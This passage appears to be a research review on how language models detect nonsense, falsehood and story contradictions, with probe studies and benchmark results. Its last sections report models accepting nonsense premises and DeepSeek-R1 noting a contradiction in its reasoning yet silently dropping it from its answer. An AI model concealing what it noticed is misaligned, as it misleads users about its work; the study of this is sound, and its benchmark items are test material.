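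Even a clean result would apply only to how a model writes. It would not show whether the model uses the direction when it reads "Someone baked a cake inside a sigh". The natural test is to remove the direction from the hidden states and see whether the model treats the sentence differently.

### Neither true nor false

Many researchers have studied truth instead of possibility, training probes to separate true statements from false ones, for example statements that put a city in the right or wrong country. These probes place every input on a scale from false to true, even inputs that don't belong on it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that a probe needs a third class. They define a statement as true for a model if what the model learned in training supports the statement strongly enough, false if it supports the negation strongly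 enough, and neither if the support for both is too weak.

A two-dimensional example shows how a direction computed only from true and false statements can misclassify statements that are neither. If true statements average (2, 0) and false ones average (−2, 0), the difference-of-means direction is (4, 0). If statements that are neither cluster around (1, 3), the dot product of that point with the direction is 4, which puts them on the true side. Their second coordinate distinguishes them from the other two groups, but it doesn't affect the dot product because the direction's second component is 0.

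Researchers tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. For the third class of statements, they invented names that no model can have learned anything about, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." With a real name, as in "The city of Bissau is in Congo," a researcher can label the statement false but does not know whether the model's training data mentioned Bissau.

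Unlike the usual probe, theirs has separate directions for true, false and neither, and it looks at all the tokens of a statement instead of only the last. A first classifier finds which tokens in, say, the true statements look most unlike the rest. The training then excludes tokens that come before the claim is complete, such as those in "The city of Riga is in", and a second classifier learns from the remaining tokens. Finally, a softmax turns the three scores into probabilities.

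Two-way probes often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false, even after Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added a procedure that let the probes abstain when unsure. The probes also confidently classified words like "the" and "of" near the start of a sentence, before the sentence contained a claim. Asking the models directly with a multiple-choice question also worked poorly because many models overused one answer. Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, labeled too many statements false. Both kinds of three-way probe did much better, and the one that uses every token transferred best between subjects.

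The directions for true and false were not opposites. For the new probe, their effective rank, which measures how many independent directions a set of vectors spans, was 1.93, close to the maximum of 2. Opposite directions would lie on one line and have an effective rank of 1.

Their steering test has the kind of control that the experiment with the child and the spoon lacked. They stopped each statement just before its decisive words, pushed the last hidden state forwards or backwards along a direction, and recorded the change $\Delta$ in the log-probability of the correct ending and of a random ending of the same length. The quantity of interest is

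$$\beta = (\Delta^{+}_{\text{correct}} - \Delta^{-}_{\text{correct}}) - (\Delta^{+}_{\text{random}} - \Delta^{-}_{\text{random}}).$$

If the forward and backward pushes change the correct ending by 2 and −1, and the random ending by 0.5 and −0.5, the differences are 3 and 1, so $\beta$ is 3 − 1 = 2. A push that disturbed all endings alike would give zero. Scaled by the noise in the measurements, the effect was 0.439 for the new probe's truth direction and 0.155 for the ordinary difference-of-means direction. Another method for finding truth directions came close to the new probe, at 0.411, although it classified statements less well, so steering and classification performance do not always go together. Because the test used only the truth directions, it is evidence that models use something like a truth signal, but not that they use the signal for "neither".

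It is also unclear how much "neither" has to do with nonsense. A sentence about Staakess is intelligible, and a reader might assume Staakess was a real town. The probe may be detecting that a name is unfamiliar. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that invented names are a stand-in that needs further validation.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, separated unfamiliarity from lack of truth by adding fictional statements such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." Like the invented statements, these are not true of the real world, but the models have probably seen them before. In 21 models, the researchers retrained a truth probe several times, each time labelling one group of these untrue statements as true, and measured what share of actually true statements the probe stopped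 classifying as true. The share was under 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word meanings. This suggests that the hidden states clearly separate true statements from both fictional and invented ones, so relabelling a whole group hardly affects how the probe classifies the true ones.

The models' answers were far less stable. When the prompt began with 100 invented statements from the same subject, the models no longer accepted about half of the true city statements they had previously called true. When the prompt began with fictional statements instead, they no longer accepted 27%. The contrast with the probe is less striking than it looks, because retraining a probe leaves the model's hidden states unchanged, while adding statements to the prompt changes them. The answers do show that unfamiliar claims change a model's answers more than familiar fictions do.

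*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) extended the three-way probe to larger models, applying it to 12 chat models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and interpreted "neither" as suspended belief. For each claim P that the probe classified as true, the study put other claims that the probe had not classified as false in front, in the form "Given x, P", and counted how often the probe still supported P. A claim such as "Oslo is in Norway" is fragile by this measure if adding these other claims reduces the probe's support for it. Among claims that the probe rated equally likely to be true, the more fragile ones moved more when a user challenged the model in conversation, in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject. The probe's output is thus correlated with how these models behave, but treating "neither" as suspended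 belief is an interpretation.

Lepori and colleagues tested sentences about cakes inside sighs, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested sentences about invented towns, but neither study tested both. Whether the two kinds of fault share a direction in any model is still unknown. A similar issue arises with questions, which are neither true nor false, and researchers have looked for separate directions that mark questions with no proper answer.

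### Grammar as a separate direction

A sentence can also be ungrammatical, and a probe for nonsense would be of little use if it detected only bad grammar. Similarly, a probe for grammar might detect only that a sentence is improbable.

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang and colleagues trained a grammar probe on 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and on damaged copies of them. Its scores correlated only weakly to moderately with sentence probability (0.09 to 0.47, depending on the model and test set). A second probe predicted sentence probability from the same hidden states with an $R^2$ (the share of the variation it explains) between 0.51 and 0.68. Adding probability as an input did not consistently improve the grammar probe. So the hidden states hold much of the information in the probability, plus something about grammar that the probability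 obscures. The grammar probe also worked on languages it was not trained on. On Swedish sentences, the English-trained probe for Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.66 for probability.

That probe did worse than probability on plausibility, which is indirect evidence that grammar and sense have different directions. Li and Kim tested this directly with their difference-of-means directions. They first checked that these directions did not just track probability. For some probes, they took the grammatical examples from the least probable fifth of sentences and the ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth, so that a direction based on probability would point the wrong way. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model.

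They then tested grammar directions on other properties, including the events from Hu and colleagues, true and false statements, and ratings of how easy sentences are to picture. About 11% of these probes succeeded, and about as many did when directions for those properties were tested on grammar. When directions for one type of grammatical error were tested on another, 56% succeeded. Grammar therefore overlaps somewhat with the other properties, mostly in a few of the data sets.

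To see whether the overlap explained the success of the grammar directions, Li and Kim removed it. If $\theta$ is a grammar direction and $\phi$ a direction for some other property, then

$$\theta_{\phi} = \theta - \frac{\theta\cdot\phi}{\phi\cdot\phi}\,\phi$$

is what remains of $\theta$ after taking out everything that points along $\phi$. With $\theta = (4, 1)$ and $\phi = (0, 2)$, the remainder is (4, 0). Removing the average direction for the 26 other data sets, or the single most similar one, left the grammar probes about as accurate as before. Removing an average of 26 grammar directions reduced them to guessing, which shows that the procedure does destroy a signal when it removes the right one.

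The most useful result for nonsense comes from a test in which every sentence breaks selectional restrictions and half are also ungrammatical. A direction for general wrongness should do poorly on this test, because every sentence has something wrong with it. The grammar directions, built only from plausible sentences, separated grammatical from ungrammatical nonsense with accuracy only about one percentage point lower, on average, than on ordinary sentences.

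In this study, the grammar direction was worse than probability at ordering minimal pairs by up to 13.4 points in the smallest models, but better by up to 6.9 points in some of the larger ones. Lepori and colleagues found a similar reversal for possibility at around 2 billion parameters. The largest model in either study has 14 billion, so it is unknown how much the advantage of hidden states over probability grows in larger models.

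## Contradictions that unfold over a story

"Mary ordered a cheeseburger and fries" makes sense unless the text has described Mary, several sentences earlier, as a strict vegetarian. In most of the experiments so far, the clashing words were close together, and a probe could sometimes succeed by recognising a single odd noun such as "sigh". In a story, each sentence can be acceptable alone and follow naturally from the one before it, so no single word is odd on its own. To register the clash, a model has to carry the information about Mary's diet across the sentences in between to the word "cheeseburger", which a transformer can do only through attention.

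### How people read the vegetarian's order

Psychologists distinguish local coherence, a sentence's fit with the text just before it, from global coherence, its fit with everything earlier. Jason Albrecht and Edward O'Brien studied global coherence with the contradiction paradigm, in which a sentence clashes with something much earlier in the text. Their 1992 study used contradictions about where a character was, and their 1993 study used contradictions about what a character was like. In one version of a passage from the 1993 study, Mary eats at McDonald's at least three times a week. In the other, she has been a vegetarian for ten years and refuses anything fried. In both, she then chats with her friend Joan for half an hour and orders a cheeseburger. Readers took longer to read the sentence about the order when Mary was a vegetarian. That sentence was identical in both versions, so the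 delay must have come from the earlier description.

O'Brien and colleagues later added a version in which Joan had told people as a joke that Mary was a vegetarian. Nothing in this version contradicts the order, but readers were still somewhat slower than when Mary loved junk food. They favour the explanation that "cheeseburger" automatically reactivates anything related in the earlier text, whether or not it is still true. *What you read vs. what you know* (van Moort, 2022) describes the RI-Val model, in which this reactivation is the first of three overlapping processes. The reader then links the reactivated information to the new sentence and checks the link against memory.

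Stewart, Kidd and Haigh (2009), in *Early Sensitivity to Discourse-Level Anomalies*, point out that the 1993 study timed whole sentences, so the delay might have occurred only at the end of the sentence. They showed 30 people the passages one word at a time. In one passage, a singer stands at the centre of the stage and, four sentences later, moves to the centre of the stage. Readers slowed down at the contradictory phrase itself, and a second experiment with character traits gave the same result. Stewart and colleagues also describe an N400 study by Jos van Berkum and colleagues. After a story implying that a man had been quick, "slow" produced a larger N400 than "quick" in "Jane told the brother that he was exceptionally slow". Without the story, the difference disappeared.

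Readers who slow down at a contradiction do not always notice it. Singer, Spear and Rodrigo-Tamarit (2023), in *Text validation*, replicated the delay and then asked people to judge whether the target sentences were consistent with the text. The readers overlooked almost half of the inconsistencies. When the same sentences appeared as explicit questions, people did about as well on the inconsistent items as on the consistent ones, which suggests that they had remembered the relevant facts. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein told readers to look for contradictions, but some still missed one between neighbouring sentences and rated their comprehension as high. Human performance is therefore not a very high standard for a model that has to report a contradiction.

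### Probes and ratings on the same stories

Karin de Langis and colleagues gave stories of this kind to language models in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*. They took 18 pairs of stories from a reading study by Michelle Rizzella and O'Brien and wrote seven more with help from Anthropic's model Claude and feedback from psychologists. The two stories in a pair are identical, including the target sentence, except for a passage in the middle. In one incoherent story, Tim is getting ready to go to a formal restaurant, and in the target sentence he puts on old faded jeans. He then picks up his keys and wallet, locks the door and leaves.

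The experiments covered six open models. Four are ordinary chat models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The other two, Qwen3 8B and a version of Llama 8B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

The first measure was the perplexity of the target sentence, which is 2 raised to the power of its average surprisal in bits:

$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} S(w_t)}.$$

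If the perplexity doubles, each token is on average one bit more surprising. The second measure was a linear probe, trained separately on the hidden states of the target sentence's last token and the story's last token. As in Lee's experiment, related texts were never split between the training and test sets. For the third measure, de Langis and colleagues asked each model to rate the story's coherence from 1 to 7, using 30 variants of the prompt.

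The table gives each measure's accuracy in separating coherent from incoherent stories. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Probe at the target sentence | Probe at the story's end | Perplexity of the target sentence | Model's answers about coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.850 | 0.667 | 0.880 | 0.594 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.942 | 0.817 | 0.880 | 0.765 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.800 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.720 |
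| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.958 | 0.817 | 0.830 | 0.707 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B (reasoning) | 0.850 | 0.600 | 0.845 | 0.517 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 0.842 | 0.625 | 0.772 | 0.737 |

The probe at the target sentence did better than the model's own answers in all six cases. The models also rated the incoherent stories far too highly, with every model's average above 4, the neutral midpoint of the scale. Llama 3.1 70B separated the two versions most clearly, averaging 6.47 for coherent stories and 4.61 for incoherent ones. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 6.63 and 6.61, so its accuracy of 0.72 presumably comes from tiny differences. Asking for true or false instead of a number did not help, and when the models rated the quality of the stories, no model's averages for the two versions differed by more than a point.

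Reasoning did not close the gap. The R1-distilled Llama did worse than the ordinary Llama 8B. Qwen3 8B lowered its ratings for incoherent stories much more than Qwen2.5 7B did, but was only slightly more accurate. The two Qwen models also belong to different generations, so reasoning is not the only difference between them. Qwen3's chains of thought sometimes included objections to harmless details, such as a man named Bill doing extra workouts before and after his walks. Both reasoning models have 8 billion parameters and are weak by the standards of late 2026, so they are poor evidence of what long reasoning can achieve now.

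The sample is only 50 stories, so the fall from 0.850 to 0.667 in Llama 8B amounts to about nine stories. The probe was trained on only about 45 stories in each round, although a hidden state holds thousands of numbers. The comparison also favoured the probe. De Langis and colleagues chose the token it read and trained it on labelled examples, while the models had to find the clash unaided in response to a vague question. One of the three wordings asked for a rating of "quality" on a scale defined in terms of coherence. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) uses a more specific prompt that defines a continuity error, asks whether the story contains one, and requires the model to quote the lines that introduce the error and the earlier lines they contradict. A general problem with such results is that the probe's advantage might shrink or disappear in a fairer comparison.

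### Where the signal goes after the clash

By the end of the story, the probes had lost much of their accuracy in every model, and the smaller models' probes scored between 0.60 and 0.68. De Langis and colleagues suggest that the distinction may decay as the model processes the rest of the story, or that it may stay at the target sentence, where later tokens could retrieve it but do not do so automatically.

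Tokens cannot attend to later ones, so the sentence in which Tim locks the door cannot change the hidden states already computed for his jeans. The signal therefore stays intact where it first arose, and only the copy that attention passes to later tokens can decay. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) relies on the same property in a different experiment that adds a vector to the hidden states of every word in one numbered sentence in OLMo 3 32B, so later tokens can be affected only through attention to that sentence. If no later token retrieves the signal, a probe on the last word of the story will miss it even though it is still present in the earlier hidden states.

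The model is also unlikely to represent a judgement of coherence at the last word of a story. The rating prompts put the question about coherence after the story, so the hidden state there cannot depend on the question. Lee's probe for contradictions and paradoxes instead read the last token of a prompt with a request to judge coherence, and it did much better than chance. Lee's statements were much shorter than these stories, but the result shows that information about coherence can reach the point where the answer begins.

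A probe at that point in the story experiment could distinguish these possibilities. If the probe failed, the model would not have retrieved the signal in a form the probe could read. If it succeeded but the rating was still wrong, the model would have retrieved the signal without using it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports the second pattern on a different task. On questions a model had answered wrongly, a probe of its final layer picked the correct answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

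De Langis and colleagues argue for a loss of access by pointing out that Llama 3.1 70B had the most accurate answers and tied with Qwen2.5 72B for the most accurate probe at the end. Qwen3 8B does not fit this pattern, because its answers were the second most accurate but its probe at the end was among the least accurate. Six models are too few to settle the question.

### Contradiction or surprise

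The probes may also have detected something other than incoherence. De Langis and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden states might reflect how unexpected an event is, and that unexpected events often make a story good. Their results give this concern some support. Perplexity alone, which measures only average surprisal, separated the stories about as well as the probe in the R1-distilled Llama and slightly better in Llama 8B. The probe did clearly better in the other four models, which could mean that their hidden states hold more than surprise, or only that a trained classifier can read surprise more accurately from thousands of numbers than from one.

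A model could find Mary's order more surprising in the vegetarian version simply because "cheeseburger" is closer in meaning to "junk food" and "McDonald's" than to "cauliflower", without relating the order to what Mary would do. The version in which Joan was joking would be a useful control, because it keeps the talk of vegetarians and cauliflower but removes the contradiction. If a probe still flagged the order in that version, it would be responding to the words rather than to a contradiction. The test is demanding, though, since even human readers did not pass it completely.

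A second control would add events that are surprising but make sense. *From incoherence to mirth* describes such a design for human readers, with coherent endings, incoherent endings, and joke endings that mislead the reader at first. Both joke endings and incoherent endings violate what the reader expects, but only the joke endings make sense once the reader revises the earlier interpretation. A probe for incoherence should therefore group joke endings with coherent endings.

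### Settings and characters

The 25 story pairs contain two kinds of conflict. In ten pairs, an event clashes with the setting, as Tim's jeans clash with a formal restaurant. In the other 15, a character acts against an established trait, as Mary does. De Langis and colleagues expected the setting clashes to be easier for models, which learn what happens in restaurants during training but learn about Mary's diet only from the story. Probes were generally more accurate on the setting clashes, and perplexity rose more on them too.

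The perplexity gap between trait and setting clashes is less meaningful than the raw figures suggest. In the 18 original pairs, Llama 3.1 70B's average perplexity rose from 6.3 to 11.7 for clashes with a trait, and from 16.0 to 31.3 for clashes with a setting. The second rise is larger in absolute terms, but both are close to a doubling, or about one extra bit per token. For Llama 8B and Qwen2.5 72B, the proportional rise was larger for traits. Much of the difference therefore arises because the target sentences in the setting stories are less predictable even when they are coherent. The remaining evidence comes from the probes, which used only 10 and 15 pairs.

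De Langis and colleagues found no such asymmetry in human readers, who spent an average of 1,968 milliseconds on the target sentence in setting stories and 1,914 in trait stories, a difference that was not statistically significant. But they had too little data to test whether a contradiction slowed readers more in one kind of story than in the other, so these averages are weak evidence of how sensitive people are to each kind of conflict. Van Moort tracked readers' eyes and found that contradictions of background knowledge disrupted reading for longer and more widely than contradictions of the earlier text. This division matches the one between setting and trait stories only roughly, since readers also need background knowledge to see that a vegetarian wouldn't order a cheeseburger, but the result suggests that people may not treat all contradictions alike either.

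### Coherence illusions

Some contradictions go unnoticed because another part of the text happens to match the critical word. Like the Moses illusion, these coherence illusions depend on similarity, but the misleading word is in the text itself. *When Context Misleads*, by Ece Takmaz and colleagues, tests for them in ten models trained on Dutch text, six of them only on Dutch. One set has 144 short texts, four versions each of 36 stories. In one story, Megan finds a fruit bowl in a hotel lobby. The text mentions one fruit she ate and another she did not, and ends with her eating an apple "again" the next morning, which implies that she had eaten one before.

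The table gives the average surprisal, in bits, of the critical phrase ("an apple" in Megan's story) over all 36 stories. Megan's story illustrates the four versions. The models are GEITje, a Dutch model with 7 billion parameters, and a Dutch version of GPT-Neo with 125 million.

| Version, as in Megan's story | Coherent? | Earlier mentions of the critical word | GEITje 7B | GPT-Neo 125M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
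| ate a yellow apple, but not a green apple | yes | 2 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| ate a yellow apple, but not a green pear | yes | 1 | 4.7 | 7.1 |
| ate a yellow pear, but not a green apple | no (illusion) | 1 | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| ate a yellow pear, but not a green pear | no | 0 | 17.4 | 13.3 |

In GEITje, a misleading match, such as the apple that Megan did not eat, halved the surprisal of the contradiction. People also read an incoherent text more easily when the misleading word matches, and the models' surprisal predicted how long readers looked at the critical words. The match only partly misled GEITje, since the contradiction still had higher surprisal than either coherent text.

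GPT-Neo, the smaller model, was misled more thoroughly than GEITje. A second set of stories has two characters each. In one, a manager eats a pear, an assistant eats an apple, and the manager then "again" eats an apple. GPT-Neo's surprisal at the critical phrase averaged 9.5 bits in illusions like this one and 9.4 bits in the corresponding coherent texts, such as the one in which the manager had eaten an apple and the assistant a pear. Its surprisal thus depended on how many times the word had already occurred, and hardly at all on who had done what. GEITje did distinguish the two, with an average surprisal of 8.5 bits in the illusions and 4.9 bits in the coherent texts.

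Two further measures concern how a model looks up earlier words. Each layer contains several attention heads, which weight the earlier tokens independently. The entropy of a head's weights $a_j$ is

$$H = -\sum_j a_j \log_2 a_j,$$

which is 0 if all the weight falls on one token and 2 bits if the head divides it equally among four. Takmaz and colleagues compared the illusion with the plainly incoherent version and found that, in the medium-sized Dutch GPT-2, most of the heads whose entropy differed were in the later half of the network. But they measured entropy at "again", before the model had processed "apple". At that point neither text was incoherent yet, and the two differed only in the misleading detail, such as the fruit that Megan had left alone.

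Energy, the other measure, comes from models of associative memory, which retrieve the stored item most similar to a cue. Attention does something comparable when it matches a query $q$, computed for the current token, against a key $x_i$ for each earlier token. The energy is

$$E = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\beta\,x_i\cdot q} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,q\cdot q + c,$$

where $\beta$ is a scaling constant and $c$ depends on the number of keys and the length of the longest one. A good match should give a low energy. With the critical word as the query, however, the texts with no earlier match generally had the lowest energy and those with two had the highest. Takmaz and colleagues suggest that several matching keys raised the score, but the formula implies the opposite. If $\beta$ is 1 and the query's similarities to three keys are 3, 0 and 0, the logarithm is 3.09. If two keys match, so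 that the similarities are 3, 3 and 0, it is 3.72, which lowers the energy. Something else must differ between the texts, and it is unclear what the measure picks up.

For more direct evidence, Takmaz and colleagues set the output of the 25 heads in the medium GPT-2 whose entropy differed most to zero. Surprisal changed in the three versions that mention the critical word earlier, but stayed the same in the one that does not. The heads therefore seem to help link the critical word to its earlier mention, whether or not that mention makes the text coherent. Removing 25 randomly chosen heads would show how specific the effect is to these heads.

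The same mechanism would explain why, at the critical word, the medium GPT-2's hidden states for the illusion lay close to those for the coherent version with two earlier mentions. Attention retrieves by similarity, so "apple" draws information from an earlier "apple" even if the text says that Megan did not eat it. To mark the contradiction, the hidden state would also have to reflect the word "not", or which person ate which fruit.

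A linear probe of the model's final layer identified which of the four versions a text belonged to with 71.88% accuracy, against 25% for guessing. Takmaz and colleagues conclude that the model keeps track of the text quite well, but a probe using only the number of earlier mentions of the critical word would average 75%, because it would always recognise the versions with two and with none and would guess between the two versions with one. The errors were mostly coherent texts confused with the illusion, as expected if the hidden state encodes a repeated word more clearly than a broken implication. The accuracy is also somewhat inflated, because it comes from the point in training where the probe did best on the test texts.

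Takmaz and colleagues probed only this GPT-2 model, so it remains open whether the contradiction would show more clearly in the hidden states of GEITje, whose surprisal does separate the illusion from the coherent texts.

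## What models say about nonsense, unprompted and when asked

When someone asks a chat model a faulty question, the model usually has to point out the fault without being told to look for one. The models that rated the stories about Mary and Tim, by contrast, had a prompt that raised the subject of coherence.

### Pushback on professional jargon

BullshitBench consists of 100 nonsense questions, which are put to models as ordinary requests with no hint that anything is wrong. Peter Gostev wrote them using 13 techniques. One question he has used asks how much of the variation in a team's deployment frequency to attribute to indentation style, and how much to the average length of variable names. In *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Gostev (2026) contrasts two replies. One of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models answered, "You can't meaningfully measure this." A Gemini model from Google also objected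 at first, but then called both measures strong proxies for engineering culture and code quality, which gives the user a reason to go ahead.

Three other models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade every reply as clear pushback, partial recognition or accepted nonsense, and the final score is the average of their grades. In a snapshot from the first half of 2026, Arena reported results for 88 configurations, counting the same model separately for each amount of reasoning it was allowed. The share of replies with clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91%. These were the best results of several developers:

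| Developer | Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| xAI | Grok 4.20, several agents together | 67% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |

Newer models did not reliably do better. OpenAI's models improved from 12% (GPT-4o) to 48%, but Google's rose from 15% to 48% and then fell to 37% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 within a few releases. These results don't cover models released later in 2026, and a jump as large as Anthropic's is a reason not to assume that the ranking still holds.

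Size explains little of how well a model does. Arena found that larger models tended to do better among those with published sizes, but DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, scored 13%, and Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion, scored 78%. In the talk, Gostev plotted a small set of open models by size and saw no clear pattern. Arena concludes that developers can train models to push back on nonsense. Anthropic's jump fits that conclusion, but Arena did not examine how any of the models were trained.

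### When more reasoning does not help

Arena found that a larger reasoning budget often made models less likely to push back on questions that have no answer. It suggests that training for reasoning rewards models for solving whatever problem they are given. Gostev offers the same hypothesis after reading reasoning traces from GPT-5.4. The traces contained brief doubts about the premise, followed by many paragraphs of trying to solve the problem anyway. In some traces the doubt came up again later, but the attempt to find a solution continued.

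*BullshitBench v2*, the blogger Ashita Orbis' analysis of 8,000 of the benchmark's published replies, compares 25 pairs of configurations that differ only in the amount of reasoning. More reasoning raised the score in 8 pairs, lowered it in 11 and made no significant difference in 6. On a scale from 0 (accepted nonsense) to 2 (clear pushback), it raised the average by only 0.043 for Claude models and lowered it by only 0.037 for the others, though the drop for Moonshot's Kimi models was much larger, at 0.273. It is safer to conclude that more reasoning does not reliably help than that it makes models worse at pushing back on nonsense.

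Some of the losses may come from the grading. The judges are told to consider whether the answer outweighs the pushback, and a long reply can bury an objection. Reasoning made Claude's replies 47 characters shorter on average and other models' replies 155 characters longer. Across the 25 pairs, the correlation between the change in length and the change in score was −0.379, in the direction Ashita Orbis expected. But it accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the score changes, so length is at most part of the explanation.

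### Pushback is not the same as detection

Arena's write-up and the benchmark's charts use "detection rate" for the share of replies that clearly push back. Ashita Orbis objects that the score measures what a model tells the user. A model that recognises the nonsense and then helps anyway gets the same zero as one that shows no sign of recognising it. Asked about the "fiduciary intensity" of the paragraphs in a board resolution, Gemini 2.0 Flash said this was not a standard legal term, offered a definition, and built a scoring framework around it. All three judges gave the reply zero.

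Ashita Orbis estimated how common such replies are by searching the failed replies for phrases such as "nonsensical" and "not a real concept", which appeared in 194 of 3,242 (6%). The search probably missed many objections in the failed replies, since it found these phrases in only about a third of the replies graded as clear pushback, all of which should contain an objection. A wider search that included words like "metaphor" raised the figure to about 25%, but those words were more common in failed replies than in successful ones, because models often use them to introduce an answer ("I love this metaphor!").

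The judges' instructions give a score of zero to a reply that reinterprets the jargon as a metaphor and then answers. This rule is debatable, because Olsen and Padó found that readers accept many odd sentences given a suitable context, and a user who writes of the "half-life" of an audit trail may mean something by it. But the benchmark's questions come with no such context, and a reply that invents a meaning without mentioning it gives the user no chance to correct it.

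Ashita Orbis makes a stronger claim about Gemini 3 Pro. With reasoning off, the model opened its reply to a legal question with "There is zero attributable elasticity." With reasoning on, it called the question "magnificent" and answered it using theories from psychology and legal practice. Its score fell from 2 to 0, but Ashita Orbis thinks the second reply shows a deeper understanding of why the premise fails. The quoted words are poor evidence for that. A model can discuss cognitive fluency articulately without registering that the question has no answer, and finding out whether it did would require looking at its hidden states.

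The objection hardly changes the ranking. Moving the 194 replies up to the middle grade would raise the average score from 0.428 to 0.483 for DeepSeek and from 1.352 to 1.364 for Anthropic. Ashita Orbis' *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"* also acknowledges that scoring only what the user sees is a coherent choice for safety, since someone who receives a treatment plan based on a made-up medical concept is misled whatever happened inside the model.

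Using models as judges is another source of error. The three judges disagreed about 30% of the replies, and the Gemini judge gave the middle grade only 5.2% of the time. The GPT judge scored OpenAI's models 0.261 points higher than the other two judges did. The Claude judge did not favour Claude, and models that, according to Anthropic, other companies had trained on Claude's outputs scored no better than independent ones. Ashita Orbis discloses having done the analysis with Claude Code, an Anthropic product. None of this could explain a gap as wide as the one between 91% and 13%.

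### Contradictions in mathematical problems

Contradictory numbers in a math problem are an objective flaw, whereas people can disagree about whether jargon is meaningful. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces PCBench, a test built from such contradictions. One problem describes a library of 50 books, half of them in English, 10% in German and the rest in Spanish. The flawed version adds that 20% of the books are in German and asks how many are in Spanish. A model that ignores the addition answers 20, while one that pushes back points out that the two percentages for German can't both be right.

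The test has 1,200 base problems, from school arithmetic to olympiad questions, with four kinds of flaw. In a quarter of the problems, one premise directly contradicts another, as in the library example. In another quarter, a premise contradicts something that follows from several premises together. The rest include a worked solution with a mistake in it, and the model must either continue the solution or answer a further question about it. Each problem has a sound version, a flawed version, and a flawed version with an instruction to check the premises for errors. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 inserted the flaws, and its o3-mini judged whether each reply identified the flaw and explained it.

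Fifteen models took the test. These are the results for some of them:

| Model | Reported the flaw unprompted | Reported it when told to check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 19.6% | 67.7% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 4.0% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 38.2% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning off | 24.7% | 70.0% |
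| Qwen3 235B, reasoning on | 35.3% | 70.1% |

When briefly told to check for errors, every model reported flaws more often, and o4-mini went from the lowest rate of all to one of the highest. Most models could therefore find most of the flaws but did not report them by default. These higher rates may overstate how useful the instruction would be, however, because PCBench does not test the instruction on sound problems. A model told to look for errors might also object to problems that have none, as GPT-3 did with the question about hard drives after a preamble full of nonsense.

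The two Qwen3 rows give the cleanest comparison of performance with and without reasoning, since they come from the same model. Reasoning raised its unprompted rate by about 10 points, and the smaller Qwen3 models also gained, the opposite of the result for many models on BullshitBench. But DeepSeek-R1 did half as well as DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length. The benchmarks plausibly differ because doing the sums tends to expose a conflict between two numbers, while no calculation reveals that "fiduciary intensity" is meaningless.

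Models reported direct contradictions most often, with DeepSeek-V3 above 55%, but when continuing a worked solution they rarely reported mistakes in it. DeepSeek-V3's rate fell from about 48% on the easiest problems to 29% on the hardest, which was still the best result on those. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are out of date, but more capable models could still find flaws that they don't report unless asked.

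### A contradiction that the reasoning mentions and the answer omits

A reasoning model sometimes notices a contradiction in its chain of thought but leaves it out of its final answer. In one math problem, Mariah used a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn and her grandmother used half a skein, so together they used 91 + 182 = 273 yards. The flawed version adds the claim that Mariah used 182 yards. In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly rechecked the numbers and stated that the two claims about Mariah contradict each other, but then decided that the quarter was a distractor. Its final answer was 364 yards, and it described Mariah's 182 yards as half a skein without mentioning that the question had said a quarter.

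Here the model clearly noticed the contradiction, but it settled the conflict on the user's behalf without telling the user. Li and colleagues believe the same happens in o3-mini and o4-mini, and they give an example from o4-mini. They also cite these models' low unprompted rates and high instructed rates, which is weaker evidence. A high instructed rate shows that a model finds the flaw when it looks, but o4-mini may not have looked in most of the problems where it wasn't instructed to.

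Reply length may show whether a model registers a flaw it doesn't mention. On the easiest problems, o4-mini's output averaged 331 tokens for sound versions and 782 for flawed ones, and DeepSeek-R1's rose from 956 to 2,590. GPT-4o's rose only from 195 to 219. Some of the increase must come from the extra material in the flawed problems, and some from replies that explain the flaw. But o4-mini explained very few flaws, so the rest of its increase suggests that flaws often affected its computation without being mentioned in its answer. When the prompt told DeepSeek-R1 to check for errors, its output on flawed problems fell to 1,014 tokens, nearly the length for sound ones. Telling the model that it may report an error seems to have removed much of the reasoning it otherwise used to explain the error away.

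Li and colleagues suggest that training favours completing the task over criticising it. Like Gostev's explanation, this is a guess, and neither Gostev nor Li's team tested their explanation by training a model differently.

### Asking for a judgment

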